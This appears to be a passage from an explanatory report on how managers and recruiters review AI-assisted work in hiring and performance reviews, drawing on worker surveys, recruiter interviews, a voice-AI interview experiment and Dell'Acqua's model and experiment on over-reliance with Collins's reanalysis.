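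O'Reilly asked about AI answers that workers had obtained for themselves, while Founder Reports asked about work that a colleague had handed over. An analyst might paste a chatbot's market summary into her report unchecked, then go through her colleague's AI-written section line by line. Checking the chatbot's answer would use up some of the time she was trying to save, whereas her colleague's use of AI saves her no time and may leave her with a section to fix. Founder Reports' *Nearly Half of U.S. Workers Have Had to Fix a Coworker's AI-Generated* (2026) reported that 45% of workers had fixed or redone a coworker's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. The share was 57% among managers and more senior staff and 38% among employees without management duties.

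The questions also measure different things. "More carefully" compares how someone reviews AI-assisted work with how they review other work. A manager who normally skims reports but reads AI-assisted ones once through is being more careful, although she may not have verified a single fact. Of the 77%, 36 points are people who said "much more carefully" and 41 points are people who reported a smaller change. O'Reilly's figure is about verifying, but TechRadar doesn't give the question, so it is unclear whether the 24% always verify or usually do, which is an important difference.

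Taking extra care with a colleague's AI-assisted work also depends on knowing that they used AI, and people often don't disclose it. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 57% of employees who use AI had at some point concealed their use or presented AI output as their own.

The difference between the two countries is a weaker explanation. Founder Reports' *How AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload* cites a Clear Spark Digital survey of more than 2,000 Americans, in which only 17% said they always verify AI-generated information. That is lower than the British figure, so Americans too seem to check their own AI answers much less than they say they check their colleagues' work.

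Other surveys have used different wording to ask about checking AI output. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports on a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a market-research company. Resume Now, another site for job seekers, asked workers how often they review AI output before using it.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Verify accuracy most of the time or always | 56% |
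| GWI, in ITPro | UK business leaders | Verify most of the time | 29% |
| O'Reilly, in TechRadar | UK workers | Verify before going ahead | 24% |
| Clear Spark Digital, in Founder Reports | Americans | Always verify | 17% |
| Resume Now | Workers | Rarely or only occasionally review before use | 35% |

The surveys can be used to argue either that workers check AI output carefully or that they hardly check it at all. The 17% and 56% figures may describe similar behaviour, since the first excludes people who verify most of the time and the second includes them. GWI also let respondents say that they cross-check with a different AI tool, an option the other surveys apparently lacked, and 36% of its business leaders chose it. Some of them might have chosen "verify" in another survey. Whether cross-checking should count as verification depends on whether the second tool would make the same mistakes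 as the first.

The companies' conclusions tend to match their businesses. An O'Reilly executive told TechRadar that the answer was better training, and GWI's chief executive recommended evidence from real people, which is what market researchers supply. Censuswide, O'Reilly's pollster, also questioned 1,000 UK business decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, an AI company, and found nearly the opposite problem. According to Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*, employees spend so much time checking and redoing AI-generated work that it could cost large UK businesses £29 billion a year in unrealised value. Many workers may check too little while others check too much, but neither company has shown how much checking would be right.

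A manager who asks a chatbot whether to promote someone is in the same position as the workers in O'Reilly's survey. She asked for the answer herself, she is probably short of time, and there may be no one to review it after her. The 77% figure from Founder Reports is a better guide to what she does when the personnel department sends her an assessment she knows AI wrote.

### Asking different people different questions

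A survey can measure the effect of a description by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, did this in a regular business survey by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. They contacted 11,748 German firms in the summer of 2026, and the final sample had 1,435, about one in eight. The questionnaires went to chief executives, and in an earlier round 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members.

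Every respondent imagined a lasting need for extra capacity in work that entry-level employees usually do. One version described standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. The other described tasks that required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how likely their company would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, and how important it would be for a human to review the AI's results critically.

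The average likelihood of using AI instead of hiring was 3.21 for standardised tasks, slightly above the middle of the scale. After allowing for differences between the firms, it was 0.54 points lower for complex tasks, slightly below the middle. The importance given to human review was 4.32 for standardised tasks and 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

Because the versions were assigned at random, the two groups of firms should be alike on average in everything else, including how enthusiastic their managers are about AI and how much they like to sound responsible. If managers in both groups exaggerate the importance of human review by about the same amount, subtracting one average from the other cancels out the exaggeration. The difference of 0.15 can then be accurate even if 4.32 is far too high.

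Other results in the study lack this protection. Firms scored 0.26 points higher on willingness to use AI instead of hiring for each additional type of AI application they already used. Experience with AI may make managers keener to replace junior staff with it, but it could equally be that keen managers adopt more AI. In another question, 31% of managers who gave an answer expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, while 5.5% expected an increase. These are managers' forecasts about their own firms, and nobody can yet compare them with what the firms do.

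Although managers were randomly assigned, the decisions were still imagined, and rating human review 5 out of 5 takes almost no effort, while reviewing every output takes hours. Routine tasks already averaged 4.32, which left little room for complex tasks to score higher, so the small effect may partly reflect the scale. The two versions also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether managers were reacting to the need for judgement, the need for context or the particular examples.

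The method would suit questions about checking AI output. A pollster could ask half the respondents how often they check it and the other half how often they use it without checking, then measure how much of the gap between surveys comes from wording.

### What people can and can't report about their own checking

Surveys track change well when researchers repeat the same questions. Gillespie and colleagues asked separate samples in 17 countries some of the same questions in 2022 and 2024. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust in it for work fell slightly. The wording was the same in both years, so it is unlikely to explain the change.

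Surveys can give a minimum estimate of careless AI use. Respondents have little reason to falsely say they failed to check AI output, and Gillespie and colleagues think that even their anonymous survey may understate such failures because people want to look good. It is harder to tell whether managers overstate or understate their use of AI. Most managers in Resume Builder's survey said their company encourages them to use it in managing people, so some may have claimed to use it more than they do.

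People can't report errors they didn't notice. A manager may honestly answer in a survey that she read an AI summary of an employee's work critically, even though she missed that it left out a client the employee won in March. Any survey question about how well people check AI output has this limit, however good the sample and wording.

Surveys can avoid the problem of people judging themselves by asking managers about their employees' mistakes. In Resume.org's *AI Slop Crisis* (2026), a survey of 1,146 US managers, 70% said they had seen at least one AI-related mistake by a direct report in the past year. Resume.org, which sells an AI-powered résumé builder, opened its announcement with losses of more than $50,000, but only 5% of managers reported a loss that large. The survey covers only mistakes that managers noticed, and managers had to guess whether AI was the cause when employees didn't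 say how they had produced their work.

Surveys can also ask what people did with a particular piece of output, which they may remember better than their general habits. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) did this for ten common work tasks, surveying 1,106 employed adults from a panel that recruits by postal address. People can't volunteer for the panel, so it represents the workforce better than most online polls. In AI-assisted tasks, workers used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% with no changes. These figures don't measure trust or carelessness, because a worker may check every number in a correct report and change nothing, while another may rewrite the opening in her own style without checking anything.

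Researchers could check survey answers against usage logs. Personnel software can record whether a manager opened an employee's file before she accepted a recommendation, how long she kept it open and whether she changed anything. None of the surveys above matched its answers with such records. Even reports of simple actions may be inaccurate. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which surveyed the general public, found that 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links in them, but it notes that some respondents may behave differently from what they report. In experiments, too, people's reports of how much they rely on AI match their behaviour only loosely.

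Logs would also miss a manager's phone call to someone who has worked with the candidate, and they would count a file she opened but didn't read. They can't show that she approved a bad recommendation unless someone has established that it was bad. An employer could better measure whether managers catch bad recommendations by adding practice cases with deliberate mistakes to their work and counting how many they send back.

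## How AI shapes a decision before anyone makes it

In much of hiring, AI drafts the job description, the interview questions, the scoring guide and the notes on what each candidate said, but doesn't recommend whom to hire. A manager uses these documents to judge the candidates. She may make the choice herself, but by criteria that she didn't write and may not have read closely.

### One hire, stage by stage

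Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI, the kind that produces text. The paper divides hiring into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and the offer. Suppose the sales manager has promoted her account executive to team leader and has to replace him. The recruiters' accounts suggest where AI could be involved.

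In job design, a manager tells a recruiter what she is looking for. A director of recruitment with 27 years' experience said that his team has Google's Gemini transcribe these conversations, sort them into themes, and draft the interview questions and scoring guide, and that "we don't have to do too much beyond that". If a sales manager happens to mention large clients twice, "experience with large clients" may become an item in the guide, though she never decided to score candidates on it.

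This director's recruiters had used such a guide without reviewing it, and they hadn't noticed that the seventh item didn't belong there. The guide ranked candidates badly because of that item. The recruiters asked him whether they should have questioned the candidates about it.

In sourcing, recruiters look for people who haven't applied. Some ask ChatGPT to write the search, a string of keywords joined by "and" and "or". Someone who describes her experience in different words never appears in the results, so nobody decides to reject her. One recruiter still ran her own searches because they found better candidates.

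When screening applicants, one junior recruiter asks ChatGPT to rate, as a percentage, how closely each résumé matches the job description. If AI also drafted the description, the percentage partly measures how well the résumé fits AI's version of the job. Another recruiter said she doesn't necessarily double-check the applicants her company's AI filters out. An AI agent approves 15% of applicants for a third recruiter, who moves them to the next stage "almost blindly". *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, notes that recruiters who receive thousands of applications can't examine them all, and may concentrate on people who passed an AI interview.

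One recruiter uses an AI tool to record interviews, summarise the answers and list the candidate's questions, then puts the result in the file for the hiring manager. The file also includes the full transcript, but he said that people very rarely look at it. Another recruiter asks an AI tool to summarise a particular topic, such as experience with large corporate clients, and copies the summary into the candidate's scorecard. A strength that came up under another topic may be left out.

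A sales manager choosing between two finalists could be reading AI summaries of their answers to AI-drafted questions and scoring those answers with an AI-drafted guide. Few hires may involve AI at every stage, but a single unreviewed item in the guide can affect the outcome.

### Who the recruiters thought was deciding

The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled hiring decisions. The director whose team uses Gemini for its scoring guides said, "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". The recruiter who advanced candidates "almost blindly" still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot only followed her instructions. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. It shapes how recruiters judge people, but they overlook its influence because each task it does seems minor.

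Recruiters have long used criteria that someone else wrote, such as last year's job advert or a template from head office, and those can be just as arbitrary. But whoever wrote the template can usually explain why an item is in it. The recruiters with the faulty guide couldn't explain the item in theirs because they didn't know it was there.

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, Zhao and Wei (2026) examined 40 works and recorded what the system in each was allowed to do (observe, recommend, prepare or execute) separately from who made the final employment decision. A company can truthfully report that humans make every final decision even if AI prepares everything they read.

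Many recruiters hadn't freely chosen to use AI. One said using it to be more productive would be among her company's goals for every department in the next year. Applicants added to the pressure. Recruiters said people now use AI to apply for jobs they are plainly unqualified for, so recruiters use AI to filter them out. Some recruiters are now suspicious of résumés that match the job description perfectly. Several had gone back to relying on gut instinct and cultural fit, which earlier research has linked to bias.

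Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters were losing skills, especially junior ones. A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it, and couldn't think of any task she shouldn't give it. Another had AI write her screening questions for technical jobs and said, "I'm just reading from a prompter". She thought she would know far more if someone trained her in the technology. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations of plant operators. But the researchers didn't test anyone's skills, and a recruiter in her first year would lack some of them anyway. One recruiter, though, learned to write Excel formulas from ChatGPT and can now write some of them alone.

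According to Surati and colleagues, recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency, but the interviews support this less firmly than the other findings. One participant said that AI saved 60% of the day, and another that it helped "massively". The evidence that AI hadn't improved results comes largely from one recruiter, who said that nobody's placements had shot up and that AI-polished applications were leading to bad hires. But others described work that AI had created, such as writing two-paragraph prompts and investigating whether an applicant was a real person.

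The sample was small and self-selected. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 took part. Two more participants came through referrals, and one was an acquaintance. People with strong views may have been more willing to talk. All the participants had used generative AI in hiring, so the study can't show how common that is. They described their work from memory, and three held back details because of company policy. The interviews show how AI can come to set the criteria for a hire, but not how often that happens or whether companies hire worse people as a result.

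### What an override rate misses

An employer may check whether its managers think for themselves by counting how often they override the software, but this works only when the software has recommended something. If the sales manager scores her two finalists from 1 to 5 on each of seven items in an AI-drafted guide, she may have no recommendation to override.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
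| Items one to six | 22 | 24 |
| Item seven: experience with large clients | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **27** | **26** |

The manager offers the job to candidate A. She would have chosen B without item seven, which nobody meant to include. The AI recommended neither candidate, so she had no recommendation to override, and the employer's records show the decision as hers alone.

If the software had also scored the candidates with the same guide, it would probably have ranked A first too. The records would then show that the manager agreed with it, and her agreement might look like independent confirmation. The more of the preparation AI does, the more often a manager may agree with its recommendations, even if she reviews each one carefully.

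Asking the manager for her own answer first wouldn't solve the problem, because that answer would also come from the AI's guide. Researchers would have to vary the material itself, for example by giving some managers an AI-drafted guide and others a human-written one, then comparing whom they hire. *Better Together* does something similar in one experiment, where every candidate completes an AI interview but only some recruiters see the AI's report on it. The hiring managers who later meet the candidates don't see the reports or know what the experiment is testing.

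An employer can run a simpler check on past hires by removing one item at a time from the guide and seeing whether the top candidate changes. If removing an item often changes the result, someone should be able to explain why the item is there.

### When AI conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, varied how a company collected information about job applicants but left the hiring decision to people. The company, PSG Global Solutions, recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applications to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 applicants, and human recruiters interviewed 13,557. The other 13,396 could choose between the two, and 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI.

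The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job, without a recommendation from the agent.

The AI's interviews were better, and more of its applicants stayed in the job. The firm's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and 48% predicted that fewer of its applicants would stay.

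| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Still in the job after a month | 46 | 54 | 17% |

The increase in people still employed after a month came from the earlier stages of hiring. About 82% of those who started the job were still there a month later, whether AI or a human had interviewed them. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, wrongly reports that AI-interviewed people who had started work were 6% more likely to stay. The 6% refers to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started work.

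The recruiters may have made more offers because the AI collected better information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, who more often ended the conversation early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI and asked it fewer questions, which made offers more likely in human interviews.

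Another possibility is that recruiters were kinder to applicants they hadn't spoken to. Recruiters who conducted an interview also evaluated it, so the experiment changed both the interviewer and whether the evaluator had met the applicant. At the firm's walk-in sites, recruiters gave AI interviews higher scores on average, 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90. But if they had simply lowered their standards, the extra hires would probably have left sooner, and they didn't. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

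Recruiters treated interview information differently when AI had collected it. After allowing for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in the interview were about ten percentage points more likely to get an offer if the recruiter had conducted it, but only seven points more likely if AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave slightly more weight to the language test. The study doesn't show whether they were right to weigh the information differently. Offers also took longer after AI interviews. Among remote applicants who went on to start work, the median time between interview and offer was 6.7 days for AI interviews and 2.6 days for human ones, which more than cancelled out the time saved by interviewing people sooner. The longer wait doesn't necessarily mean that recruiters scrutinised the applicants more, since the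 files may have sat in a queue.

The experiment shows that AI can change who gets a job without recommending anyone, and that this can help the employer. Its recruiters also had protections that some of the recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study lacked. The AI didn't write the interview guide, and the recruiters reviewed the recording and transcript and had evidence from a separate test.

The firm was hiring in bulk for entry-level jobs, so the results may not apply to a sales manager replacing one account executive. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best for now. One month is also a short time to judge a hire. In spring 2025, the system failed in 7% of interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant wouldn't talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG, which had supplied the data but had no role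 in the analysis.

### Drafting and summarising performance reviews

Managers also use AI to prepare material for performance reviews. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Most of those who described using AI to manage people had used it for performance reviews. Some had it summarise feedback from an employee's colleagues or rephrase their own comments. One used it to check an employee's work against the team's priorities, hoping to reduce personal bias. One in four managers mentioned pressure from leadership to get people to use AI. Microsoft sells these tools and encourages its staff to use them, so managers at other companies may use them less. The survey didn't measure whether AI changed anyone's rating.

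Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that JPMorgan lets staff draft evaluations with a chatbot but leaves pay and bonuses to managers' discretion. An AI-drafted review could still influence those decisions. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that many managers were already using AI to write reviews under their own rules, whether or not their employers approved.

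A draft built from emails and chats leaves out work that produced few of them. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes Joanne, who updated a table for a report and left only one digital trace of that work, a one-line email asking the central team to use the new version. An AI summary of her year would include little about the work, even if it described the email accurately. The same paper gives a hypothetical example of a manager asking AI to score an employee's communication from 1 to 10 using all their emails and chats, and warns against depending fully on such assessments. Someone who settles problems in person could get a low score.

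Polished writing can also hide how little a manager knows. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, argues that AI makes every review sound equally confident, even when the manager has seen little of the employee's work. Promotion committees used to be able to tell from a vague, clumsy paragraph that the evidence was thin. Dellarocas wants managers to use AI to find evidence instead, such as a memo in which an employee corrected a mistaken assumption, with a link to the original. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test this idea, and links wouldn't show what the AI had missed.

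A model that suggests ratings may also be too generous. *AI as the evaluator* (2026), the labour-economics institute IZA's summary of research by Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka, reports that language models are as reluctant as people to give low ratings in subjective reviews, but do better than human raters when they have objective data. A manager who starts from a flattering draft may find it harder to give a low rating.

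AI can even change the work that a manager reviews. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people were paid to write captions for 20 pictures, and either a person or an AI assessed the captions. People assessed by the AI wrote worse captions. About 20% of them used outside tools, compared with about 10% of those assessed by a person. Tool use doesn't explain the lower quality, since captions written with outside help tended to be better. Employees with careers at stake may react differently, but an employer that switches to AI assessment could end up blaming its staff for a drop in quality that the switch caused.

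## Why better AI can lead to less checking

A manager who receives a recommendation from AI has to decide how much effort to put into checking it. As the AI improves, more of that checking turns out to be unnecessary, so she has less reason to do it. But the AI still makes some mistakes, and she becomes less likely to notice them. Economists have asked whether a better AI can therefore lead a company to make worse decisions.

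*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer that wants a person to put effort into learning about the options before choosing. Such an employer has more reason to leave the decision to that person and less reason to invest in making its AI reliable. Stanford HAI's article about that work, *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, gives the example of human resources managers who put less effort into finding outstanding candidates. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) sets out a simpler model and tests it on professional recruiters.

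### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose a recruiter must accept or reject job candidates, each of whom is either good or poor. Before she knows anything about a candidate, the chance that the candidate is good is p. An AI gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. The chance of a score near s is proportional to s^(a−1) for good candidates and to (1−s)^(a−1) for poor ones, where a is the AI's precision. If a is 1, good and poor candidates are equally likely to get any given score, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and poor candidates' scores towards 0.

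Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the score into the chance that the candidate is good:

chance = p·s^(a−1) / (p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1))

If half the candidates are good and a is 2, this simplifies to s, so a candidate who scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of being good. If a is 3, that chance is 84%.

The recruiter can go along with the score without effort, or she can check, which tells her for certain whether the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort of checking reduces that by C. Suppose C is 0.2 and the candidate has an 84% chance of being good. Accepting the candidate unchecked is then worth 0.84 on average and checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she doesn't check. If the chance were 70%, she would check. In general she checks only when the chance lies between C and 1−C, here between 20% and 80%. So she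 would check a candidate with a score of 0.7 if the AI's precision were 2, but not if it were 3.

| AI's precision (a) | AI alone is right | Candidates decided without checking | Recruiter is right | Accuracy minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 80.0 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 98.6% | 80.6 |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 96.0% | 84.0 |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 96.3% | 91.1 |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 98.8% | 97.6 |

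Her accuracy falls as the AI improves, then recovers. It is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the AI alone would be right about 80% of the time. A better AI makes fewer mistakes on the candidates she doesn't check, but she also checks fewer candidates, and at first this second effect is larger. Dell'Acqua argues more generally that she makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she checks everyone, or with a perfect one, because she needn't check anyone. With any AI in between, she sometimes goes along with a wrong score.

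The last column rises throughout. The recruiter gives up a little accuracy and saves a lot of work, so a company that pays for its reviewers' time may still want the better AI. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about generative AI. Even where it replaces people's effort, their decisions can improve, since they try less mainly because they can now decide well without that effort.

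But a bad hire usually costs the company more than it costs the recruiter. She may lose a bonus, while the company may pay the wrong person for a year. Suppose the company bears the cost of both her effort and her mistakes. At a precision of 2, it would be better off without AI if a mistake costs it more than twice what it costs her. That threshold rises to four times at a precision of 3 and 15 times at a precision of 5.

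The recruiter in the model also knows how likely the AI is to be wrong about each candidate. If she knew only its overall accuracy, she would treat every candidate alike. With a checking cost (C) of 0.2, she would check everybody when the AI is right 75% of the time, because the 25% risk of a mistake is greater than that cost. If the AI were right 85% of the time, she would check nobody, and her accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%. Her accuracy minus the cost of effort would still rise, from 80 to 85.

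People seem to weigh whether checking is worth it. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, participants checked more or less depending on the stakes, their time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some also slipped into checking less without noticing. One participant recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The model leaves out such lapses, because its recruiter always chooses whether to check.

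### If checking doesn't always give the right answer

Dell'Acqua also assumes in the model that effort always yields the right answer, which keeps the mathematics simple. He expects the main tension to remain without this assumption, but with accuracy following a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one.

Suppose a recruiter who checks is right 90% of the time, and she finds checking worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. She then still checks only when the chance is between 20% and 80%. If she follows her own findings whenever she checks, her accuracy at the five levels of precision is 90%, 89.6%, 90%, 93.7% and 98.2%. It now barely falls, because she has less to lose by skipping a check that is sometimes wrong.

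The same assumption produces the paper's other theoretical result, that algorithm aversion makes decisions more accurate. A recruiter who underestimates the AI checks more candidates, which can't lower her accuracy if she never makes a mistake when she checks. For example, if the AI's precision is 3 and she believes it is 2, she checks about half the candidates instead of a quarter, and her accuracy rises from 96.3% to 99.2%. But the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra effort to her. A real recruiter who distrusts the AI may also simply overrule it when it is right.

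### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform and paid them their usual hourly rates, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so the recruiters' decisions could be checked against the candidates' measured mathematical ability.

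He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers had written programs to predict the same mathematics scores. The better AI was the best of those programs, and the weaker one combined two middling ones. The instructions stated how accurate each recruiter's AI was.

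Recruiters judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they got no feedback. The website recorded their time, their clicks to open parts of each application, and whether they agreed with the AI. After each decision, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

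The paper reports each AI's effect compared with having no AI. Adding these effects to the averages for recruiters without AI gives approximate results for each group.

| | No AI | Weaker AI (75%) | Better AI (85%) | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
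| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI made the right decision only one percentage point more often than those with the better AI. If the two AIs were equally helpful, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The paper's main claim depends on the accuracy score that includes confidence, where the gap was 0.21 points out of 10 (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). Dell'Acqua's plan, registered before the experiment, included both measures.

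On the confidence score, a decision made with extreme confidence gets 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, with less confident decisions in between. This rewards people for sounding sure. A recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time would average 7.5 by claiming extreme confidence every time, more than the 7.08 that recruiters without AI averaged. The weaker AI's advantage on this measure may therefore reflect how sure recruiters said they were more than whom they chose to interview.

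The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the better one, and chance is very unlikely to explain that. Those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the experiment shows that the weaker AI made people work longer, not that the better AI made them work less than they would have alone. This doesn't fit the model well, because in the model any useful AI reduces checking. At C = 0.2, the model's recruiter would check every candidate without AI, but only 60% of them with an AI that is right 75% of the time. Perhaps a recruiter who disagrees with a fallible adviser spends time working out who is right, which the model leaves out.

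The number of clicks barely changed, so recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on roughly the same information. They may have read it more carefully or just hesitated. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* similarly described staying active with an AI without thinking much about what it produced.

The weaker AI's advantage came mostly from recruiters who said they had considerable experience. They were right about 76% of the time with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one, while less experienced recruiters were right about 70% and 72% of the time. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones (84% compared with 87%) because they overruled it more often and were wrong whenever they did. Dell'Acqua concluded that experts are more likely to depart from AI advice and to add something useful when they do. But only 49 of the 162 recruiters were less experienced,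 or about 12 for each version of the AI, which is too few to say much about differences of two points.

The paper's abstract also says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but its tables offer little support for this. These recruiters' advantage over those without AI in right decisions was 3.3 points in the first 16 of the main applications and 3.1 points in the last 16.

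### Collins's reading

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same tables. Recruiters were right in about 72% of decisions without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. Collins concluded that the recruiters relied on it too little and that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

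The published figures show roughly where those 11 points went. Adding the share of right decisions to the share of recommendations that recruiters followed counts every right recommendation they followed twice. It counts every wrong recommendation once, because recruiters either followed it or made a right decision by rejecting it. So for the better AI:

right recommendations followed = (74.4 + 73.9 − 15) / 2 = 66.7 in every 100

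| Out of every 100 applications | Better AI | Weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67 | 52 |
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 18 | 23 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 | 24 |
| Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) | 7 | 1 |

With the better AI, recruiters rejected 18 correct recommendations and followed seven wrong ones, so under-reliance led to more than twice as many mistakes as over-reliance. Under-reliance was even clearer with the perfect AI, which recruiters overruled about 15% of the time even though the instructions said it was right in more than 99% of cases.

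The other rows illustrate Dell'Acqua's concern. The better AI made 15 mistakes in every 100 applications, and recruiters missed about half of them. Recruiters without AI misjudged 28% of applications, which suggests they would have got about four of those 15 wrong anyway, if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. On that assumption, the better AI caused about three extra mistakes in every 100 applications and prevented about five.

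The figures for the weaker AI imply that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who got more than a quarter of applications wrong without help. Recruiters who ignored the weaker AI would have agreed with it about 61% of the time by coincidence, again assuming their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, but these recruiters agreed with it only 53% of the time. The AI's mistakes may have been on applications that people find easy, or the paper's adjusted estimates may differ from the plain averages. Either way, this column is weak evidence that a worse AI makes people better at spotting errors.

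Collins also noticed that the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They also said the company was "very pleased" with the better AI's candidates and "pleased" with the weaker one's. Collins suspects that the accuracy figures made no difference but that some of the wording may have. If so, a company could keep the better AI and describe it less warmly.

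The eight practice applications can't have taught recruiters much about their AI's accuracy either, since the better AI would make about one mistake in eight and the weaker one about two. Recruiters must have depended heavily on the description of their AI. An experiment that gave the better AI the weaker one's description would show whether accuracy or wording mattered. Collins would also like the experiment repeated, and doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to.

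### Weighing the two readings

Collins has the better case on the accuracy of decisions. The gap between the two AIs was small enough to be due to chance, and following the better AI every time would have beaten every group except the one with the perfect AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results suggest the same, since people working with an AI that outperforms them usually do worse than the AI alone.

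The AI could also have beaten the recruiters on the confidence score. Collins couldn't tell how the AI would have done on this measure, but we can estimate it from the scoring rule. If it always claimed extreme confidence, an AI that was right 85% of the time would average 8.65, and even the weaker AI would average 7.75, compared with 7.37 for the recruiters who used it.

But the experiment gave recruiters little chance to add anything. They saw a few facts about strangers and had to guess a mathematics score, which was the task the engineers had built their programs to do. Dell'Acqua notes that the trade-off matters most where people have information that the AI lacks or uses less well. The sales manager choosing a team leader has worked with her account executives for years. If she stops assessing them herself because the software is usually right, her company may lose the benefit of what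 she knows about them.

If a company must keep a person in the decision, the case for the weaker AI depends on recruiters making more right decisions with it, and they may not. If they do, recruiters with the weaker AI would take about three hours longer per 1,000 applications than recruiters with the better AI and make about ten more right decisions. At $40.25 an hour, each extra right decision would cost about $13, which is cheap for a hire. But the better AI without any recruiter would make about 100 more right decisions than recruiters with either AI and need no reviewing time.

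Popular accounts have made the finding sound much stronger than it is. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in an extract published by Big Think, describes recruiters who "blindly followed" the better AI, although they overruled it about a quarter of the time. Collins quotes another passage, which says they made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, but in the paper's tables they did slightly better. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, published in 2026 by Dell'Acqua's own HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those with the better one. It doesn't mention how little their decisions differed.

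### A newer test

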